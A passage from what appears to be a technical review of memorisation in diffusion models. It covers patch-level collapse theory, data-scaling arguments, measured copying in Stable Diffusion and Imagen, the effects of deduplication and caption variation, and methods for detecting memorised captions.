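| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact empirical denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
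| Linear denoiser | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Square patches from any position | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Patches chosen from the covariance | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net with a different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A negative value means the prediction was worse than a constant image with the right average. The second U-Net shows how much agreement is possible, and no formula comes close to it on CIFAR-10 or the digits. Square patches scored 0.30 on CIFAR-10 here but 0.90 in Kamb and Ganguli's own tests, so the results depend heavily on the networks, how the patch sizes are fitted and the sampling settings. A prediction can also reach a high r² without fine detail, because coarse features account for most of the variation in photographs. That helps explain why a linear denoiser, which can generate only Gaussian samples, does so well on faces.

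The experiment with the W shows that data can determine which pixels a network uses, but architecture also affects how easily the network learns the correlations in the data. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way only reorders the rows and columns of the covariance matrix, so the best linear denoiser works equally well on shuffled images. Yet Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that a convolutional network did much worse on shuffled faces.

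The covariance also does not explain why a network should resemble a linear denoiser. The exact minimiser for the same data compares every pixel of the input with every training image. Something else, such as limited capacity or training time, must keep the network from learning that function.

### When a patch identifies its training image

The whole-image criterion for collapse also applies to patches. Hunt and colleagues consider denoisers in which each pixel receives restricted information about the noisy image and makes the best possible estimate from it. In the limit of large log n, the pixel's posterior weights collapse onto one training image if

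I(y; x_Ω) > log n,

where I(y; x_Ω) is the mutual information between the clean image and the noisy patch. Below this threshold, many training images share the weight, and two models built from separate training sets give nearly the same estimate.

Hunt and colleagues use "memorisation" to mean collapse at a single pixel, which doesn't always lead to a copied image. If distant pixels collapse onto different training images, the result is a mosaic. But when the patches are large, neighbouring pixels usually collapse onto the same image because their patches mostly overlap.

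A larger patch contains more information, and more noise removes information. For each σ there is therefore a critical patch size L_c, above which the weights collapse, and it shrinks as the noise falls. For square patches of independent Gaussian pixels with three colour values of standard deviation s, it satisfies

(3L_c²/2) log(1 + s²/σ²) = log n.

With EDM's s = 0.5 and n = 50,000, this gives:

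| σ | Critical patch side in pixels |
|---|---|
| 3 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 |

Hunt and colleagues prove that these values are lower limits for any data with the same variance at each pixel. Correlated pixels carry overlapping information, so a real patch can be larger before it identifies a training image. At high noise, L_c is proportional to σ√(log n), so ten times as many images would enlarge the critical patch by only about 10%.

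To avoid collapse throughout sampling, a model must therefore use smaller patches as the noise falls. In the example, when σ is below about 0.014, even a one-pixel patch exceeds the limit, but this hardly matters because so little noise remains.

The critical size is also close to the best size for denoising. Smaller patches leave out useful information, and larger ones make the denoiser return values from the nearest training image. In an example at σ = 1, the best patch was 7 × 7 pixels. With 5 × 5 patches, the denoiser did poorly on both a training image and a new one. With 15 × 15 patches, it restored the training image perfectly but did badly on the new one.

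### How much data larger images need

A patch that avoids collapse can still be too small to denoise well. Hunt and colleagues estimate the necessary size from the power spectrum, which measures how much an image varies at each spatial frequency k. In natural images, this power falls roughly as k^(−(2−ε)), with ε usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If ε is zero, the images are scale-invariant, meaning that enlarging or shrinking them leaves their statistics unchanged.

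The argument compares two lengths:

1. The noise has equal power at all frequencies. It matches the image's power at a frequency proportional to σ^(−2/(2−ε)). The corresponding length, L_spec, is proportional to σ^(2/(2−ε)) and is roughly the width of the best linear denoiser. A patch should be at least this wide.
2. The critical patch size L_c is proportional to σ√(log n). Hunt and colleagues prove this scaling for images whose statistics are the same at every position, with bounded variance at each pixel and entropy proportional to the number of pixels.
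3. The critical size keeps up with L_spec if log n grows at least in proportion to σ^(2ε/(2−ε)), which is L_spec^ε.
4. The largest length the model needs is the side L of the image. The required number of training images therefore grows as exp(cL^ε), for some constant c.

The introduction to the paper writes the exponent of the spectrum as 2 + ε, but this derivation requires 2 − ε.

If ε = 0, the two lengths grow at the same rate and larger images require no more data. Suppose ε = 0.2 and 50,000 images are just enough at some resolution. Doubling the image's side multiplies log n by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, which raises the requirement to about 250,000 images. For the whole-image score, doubling the side of an image with independent pixels multiplies log n by four, which raises the requirement to about 6 × 10¹⁸ images.

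Local scores can therefore avoid the curse of dimensionality. The result shows how much data is enough for each pixel to use the correlations that matter for linear denoising, but it does not guarantee that distant parts of the image fit together, so errors such as three-legged trousers can still occur.

### Tests of the patch-level boundary

Hunt and colleagues tested the criterion with 5 × 5 patches. They subtracted the average entropy of the posterior weights from log n. According to the theory, the difference should equal the mutual information at high noise and level off at log n after collapse. The measured curves matched this prediction for Gaussian data and a hierarchical mixture of Gaussians.

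The true mutual information is unknown for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, so Hunt and colleagues used an upper bound, the value for Gaussian data with the same covariance. The measured curves stayed close to this bound or below it. This is a weaker test, since a curve well below the bound would also be consistent with the theory.

They also estimated L_c directly for handwritten digits and for black-and-white versions of CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and compared it with L_spec. The two lengths grew similarly with σ, as the theory predicts for nearly scale-invariant images.

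### Agreement early in training

Kamb and Ganguli had found weaker agreement for a fully trained U-Net with attention. Hunt and colleagues compared the local formula with attention U-Nets and diffusion transformers at different points in training. They used handwritten digits, clothes, CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64 CelebA faces, with patches near the critical size.

Agreement peaked after about 10 to 30 epochs, or passes over the training set, with a median r² between about 0.85 and 0.93, and then declined slowly. At the peak, Hunt and colleagues also compared models built from two separate halves of the data. From the same starting noise, the two U-Nets, the two transformers and the two local formulas all produced very similar images.

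The start of copying is unlikely to explain the decline, because in the face experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues, copying began only after roughly 150,000 passes over the training set. The networks and optimisers differed, but the gap in training length is very large.

More plausibly, the networks begin to learn how distant parts of an image fit together. In Kamb and Ganguli's tests, the U-Net with attention often produced a coherent object where the formula gave a mosaic. The networks that Favero and colleagues trained on artificial grammars similarly learned the rules for neighbouring symbols before the rules for the whole sentence.

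Larger patches can't explain this later stage, because above the critical size the local formula starts to return training images. The networks must use distant pixels in a more limited way. Each pixel might combine a sharp view of its surroundings with a coarse view of the whole image, which could contain less information than a large sharp patch. Hunt and colleagues' criterion covers any such restriction, but patches are the only kind they compared with trained networks.

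The decline could also have other causes. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their models can't represent a network's preference for linear functions, or other effects of architecture and training. Their theory gives the amount of information a pixel can use before its weights collapse. It doesn't identify which information a fully trained network uses, so it can't predict when such a network will copy.

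## Copying in text-to-image models

A large text-to-image model has too few weights to copy its whole training set. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, report that Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 890 million weights and was trained on 160 million images, or fewer than six weights per image. The count exceeds 2 billion images if earlier training stages are included. Yet the model reproduces some training images almost exactly. Repeated images and unique captions, both common in web data, help explain this.

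### Repeated images

Suppose that an image occurs k times among the n training points, and let x be a noisy version of it. The k copies have identical terms in the empirical density, and these add up. In the notation of the random energy model, the copies have a total weight of kZ₁/(kZ₁ + Z_rest), and Z_rest is about n·e^(−I)·Z₁, where I is the mutual information between clean and noisy data. The copies therefore outweigh all other images when

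k > n e^(−I), or equivalently I > log(n/k).

For an image that appears k times among n training images, the condition for collapse has log(n/k) in place of log n, so collapse onto a repeated image happens at a higher noise level. Repeating every image equally often doesn't change that level, because n grows by the same factor as k. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*.

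Repeating an image has little effect on the exact score. If an image occurs 100 times among 160 million, the logarithm of the ratio of total images to copies falls from 18.9 to 14.3, which raises σ_c by about 15% for isotropic data. Repetition affects learning much more, because a repeated image has a larger share of the training loss. The network should fit the image with 100 copies about 100 times sooner than an image that occurs once.

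### Captions that belong to one image

A text-to-image model receives a caption along with the noisy image. The empirical score for a caption averages only over the training images with that caption. If there are m of them, and k of these are the same picture, that picture collapses when I > log(m/k). If the caption belongs to one picture only, then m = k and the threshold is zero. The denoiser returns that picture y at every noise level, and the score is

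(y − x)/σ²

even when x is pure noise. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, take this formula as their starting point.

A network that learned the exact score would copy a training image whenever a user typed that image's unique caption. The CIFAR-10 network that Gu and colleagues trained with a separate label for every image mostly did this. Large text-to-image models copy images for only a tiny share of their training captions, so they must be far from the exact score for most captions. The exact score is undefined for a caption that isn't in the training set, so the output depends on how the network extrapolates.

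### Copies found in 2022 and 2023

In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues generated 9,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using captions from LAION, the public collection of web images used to train the model. They compared the results with 12 million LAION images using SSCD, a network trained to detect copied pictures. About 170 outputs had a similarity score above 0.5. At that level they saw substantial copying, though often of only an object or background. They searched less than 0.6% of the training data, so the true number was probably higher.

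Nasr and colleagues looked for near-exact copies of whole images in the outputs of Stable Diffusion and Imagen, a non-public Google model with 2 billion weights. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023), the group behind the 2022 study used prompts written by real users.

| Model | Captions used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 9,000 random training captions | about 170 outputs with copied content (1.9%) |
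| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | those of the 350,000 most repeated images | 109 training images copied, 94 of them by a strict pixel test |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | those of the 10,000 most unusual images | none copied |
| Imagen | those of the 1,000 most repeated images | 23 copied |
| Imagen | those of the 500 most unusual images | 3 copied, each of which occurred only once |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100,000 user prompts | about 1,200 outputs with possible copied content (1.2%) |

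The rows have different denominators. The 109 copies came from 175 million generated images, 500 for each caption. Imagen's rate of 2.3% is not directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's 0.03%, because the 1,000 most repeated images are a more extreme selection than the 350,000 most repeated. The results for unusual images are better evidence that Imagen copied more. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to its greater capacity, longer training and smaller training set. The figure for user prompts includes some false matches between pictures with simple textures, but it also misses copies, because the search covered only about 40% of the training data.

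Many of the copied images appeared repeatedly in the training data. Most of those that Nasr and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion appeared at least 100 times, although the captions they chose favoured such images. In the 2022 study, a random training image appeared 11.6 times on average, while images that the model closely matched appeared 34.1 times.

Small models trained without captions also copy training images, though rarely. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, generated about a million images, and found copies of 1,280 different training images. Gu and colleagues had found none in samples of 10,000 outputs, but their samples were much smaller and they used a different test. A generative adversarial network trained on half of the data copied 361 images, and 244 of these were among the 1,280. The expected overlap by chance is about 10, so some images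 are easier to copy than others for both types of model.

### What removing duplicates achieves

Removing duplicates sets k to 1, so a duplicated image no longer gets an extra share of the training loss. Somepalli and colleagues (2023) tested this on about 50 groups of near-identical LAION images, each with at least 250 members. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced images from some of the groups, but only where the captions within a group were also similar. Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had removed duplicates before training, reproduced almost none of them, though it still produced the possible copies listed in the table, which came from user prompts.

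Removing duplicates helps less when few images are heavily repeated. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained the model. The number of copied images fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986.

Varying the captions also reduces copying. Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 LAION images. The table shows the 95th percentile of similarity between generated images and their closest training images. When images were repeated, training sampled them five times as often as the others.

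| Training images | Original procedure | With 20 extra captions per image |
|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 0.638 | 0.420 |
| Repeats with varied captions | 0.576 | 0.470 |
| Repeats with the same caption | 0.663 | 0.470 |

Repeated images with varied captions led to less copying than images without repeats. The training loss can explain this. If an image appears five times as often but has 20 captions, each pairing of image and caption appears only about a quarter as often as before, so the network has less opportunity to learn any one pairing. The effect doesn't follow from the exact score, because each caption still belongs to one picture.

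Copying also depends on what the captions say. On a smaller set of photographs, copying was lowest when all images had the same caption and highest when a captioning model described each one. Unique random words fell in between, although the exact score is the same for any unique caption. The researchers conclude that a caption helps the network retrieve an image most when it is specific and also describes the picture. They also found that copied images tended to be visually simple, even when no training images were repeated.

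Removing whole-image duplicates still leaves images that share part of their content. Suppose k product photographs share a background but show different prints on the wall. At noise levels where I exceeds log(n/k), their combined weight can dominate, and the denoiser then returns a sharp copy of the background with a blend of the prints. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, calls copies that are largely intact but vary in places "template verbatims", and found that newer systems still produced them even when their developers had removed duplicates. The systems studied included Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4.

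More recent measurements depend on what counts as copying. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) studies only template copies in Stable Diffusion 2.0, on the grounds that exact copies are much rarer in models trained without duplicates. *MMDT* (2025), a safety benchmark for several text-to-image models, ranks Stable Diffusion 2 as the model that memorises most. It finds much stronger memorisation of concepts than of pixels. For example, six open models reproduced the "Getty Images" watermark, which remains in training data after duplicates are removed because it appears on many different photographs. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) also distinguishes global from local copying, and notes that local copies are harder to detect and prevent.

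### New captions and malign generalisation

Users mostly type captions that are not in the training set, and Kim and Lee study how an oversized network responds to them. Their data are pairs of an image and a condition, such as a caption or a low-resolution version of the image. The condition determines the mean of the image exactly, and the image has Gaussian variation around that mean. Each training condition belongs to one training image, and none of the test conditions appear in the training set.

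The network is a random-features model with p features, like the one George and colleagues studied, but it also receives the condition and has a small penalty on its trained weights. The theory covers one noise level at a time, with n, p and the dimensions growing in proportion. For a new condition, it separates the error in the denoiser's average output from how much the output varies with the noisy image.

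In what Kim and Lee call malign generalisation, the average output becomes more accurate as p grows beyond n, but the output's variation falls below that of the true denoiser. The model generates the right kind of image for a new condition, but nearly the same image every time. In the limit of infinite width, the variation vanishes and the average is as accurate as an ordinary ridge regression of images on conditions.

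This happens because the target for a training condition is the same clean image whatever the noise. To fit it, the denoiser must stop responding to the noisy image. In the random-features model, the linear part of that response is the same for all inputs, so the denoiser also stops responding under new conditions. A more flexible network could still respond to the noisy image under new conditions, so this result may not hold for every architecture.

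The theory also predicts that informative conditions lead to copying in smaller networks. When n and p are much larger than d and the penalty is small, the training loss, expressed as the squared error in the noise per dimension, is approximately the average over all directions of

ρv/(σ² + ρv).

Here v is the variance that the condition leaves unexplained in a given direction, and ρ is roughly the share of the training data that the network hasn't fitted. ρ falls from 1 to 0 as p/n grows. A more informative condition lowers v, which lowers the loss at every width.

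Kim and Lee tested both predictions with U-Nets trained on 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 × 32 pixels. The condition was either a noisy or a low-resolution version of the face. When conditions were more informative, copying began in narrower networks. Wider networks also generated less varied faces for new conditions. Fewer than 0.2% of these faces were copies, except in the widest network with the least informative condition, a 2 × 2 image, where 1.9% were.

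Informative conditions are linked to copying partly by definition. If the condition is a detailed version of a training face, even the true score generates something close to that face. For noiseless low-resolution conditions, Kim and Lee show that dividing the training loss by the true score's loss removes the dependence on how informative the condition is. The theory leaves out repeated images and captions. Both its model and the U-Nets receive the condition alongside the image, rather than through the attention layers that text-to-image models commonly use.

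### How a copy shows in the learned score

Text-to-image samplers usually evaluate the network twice at each step, once with the caption and once without. They then exaggerate the difference between the two outputs, D_c and D_∅:

D_g = D_∅ + g(D_c − D_∅).

Classifier-free guidance typically uses a guidance scale g of around 7.5. At the first sampling step, the denoiser's output without a caption, D_∅, is close to the mean of the training data. Its output with a caption, D_c, is also a blurred average if the caption is ordinary. If the caption is memorised, D_c is already close to one training image, so the difference D_c − D_∅ is large.

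Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, used this difference to detect copying without access to the training set. They compared 500 captions known to cause copying in Stable Diffusion 1 with 2,000 others that they assumed did not. At the first step of a single generation, the difference was larger for a memorised caption than for an ordinary one 96% of the time. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary captions caught 76% of the memorised ones. They also used the gradient of the difference to find the words responsible, and changing those words greatly reduced copying.

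*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains how the difference leads to a copy. If D_c is close to the training image y at the first step and D_∅ is close to the mean μ, guidance gives μ + g(y − μ), which overshoots y. The next noisy input therefore contains strong evidence for y. D_∅ receives this input, though not the caption, so its output can also move towards y. If both outputs are close enough to y at the last step, the final image is a copy.

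The difference should therefore rise and then fall. Let λ be the logarithm of how much better y explains the noisy input than the other images do on average. If y has probability p₀ before the input is taken into account, its posterior log-odds are

λ + log(p₀/(1 − p₀)).

Without a caption, p₀ = k/n, so the weight of y passes one half at λ ≈ log(n/k), the same threshold as before. With a caption that gives y a probability of one half, the weight passes one half at λ = 0. The outputs with and without the caption differ most between these two values of λ and agree again at larger λ. They also agree when neither output points to y, so close agreement alone is not evidence of copying.

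Kim and colleagues tested this on 446 captions from Webster's list for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Only 135 produced a close match to their own training image in at least one of 20 attempts, partly because the list also includes template copies and captions that lead to a different training image. For these 135, the difference peaked early and then declined, but stayed larger than for the other captions during most of sampling.

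### Signs that appear before copies

A memorised image also sits in a sharp basin, where the score points inwards from every side. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, from October 2026, measures this by averaging how directly the score points inwards over a small sphere around an image. On 1,024 CelebA faces, the error on held-out images began to rise after 45,000 training steps. Basins around training images became sharper than those around held-out images at 65,000 steps, and the first copies appeared at 90,000. The number of steps before sharpening began was proportional to n, as was the number before copying began. Stopping training just before the first copies appear can therefore leave a network that has already stored some of its training images.

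The measurement used the lowest noise level, σ ≈ 0.01. Dodson and colleagues found that the middle noise range determines whether sampling produces a copy, which may be why a basin can exist at low noise before sampling from pure noise reaches it. Repeatedly adding moderate noise to generated images and then removing it revealed such basins. In a network trained on 4,096 faces, the share of copies rose from 0.1% to over 30% after 500 repetitions.

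Some stable basins do not contain a training image. In a transformer trained on 8,192 CIFAR-10 images, 50.9% of the repeated runs after 49,500 training steps settled on stripes, nearly uniform colours or other images that matched no single training image. After 200,000 steps, the share was 1%. Basins can be found using the model alone, but identifying those that contain copies requires comparison with the training set.

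The same study applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, comparing the sharpness of the basin with and without the caption. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, repeated noising and denoising raised the share of memorised captions the method detected from 53% to 87%. The simpler test of Wen and colleagues detected 84% of the same captions and ranked them better overall. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high when copying is rare. A test with that rate, applied to the captions of the 350,000 most repeated images, would flag about 3,500 ordinary captions, compared with the 109 images that Nasr and colleagues found copied.
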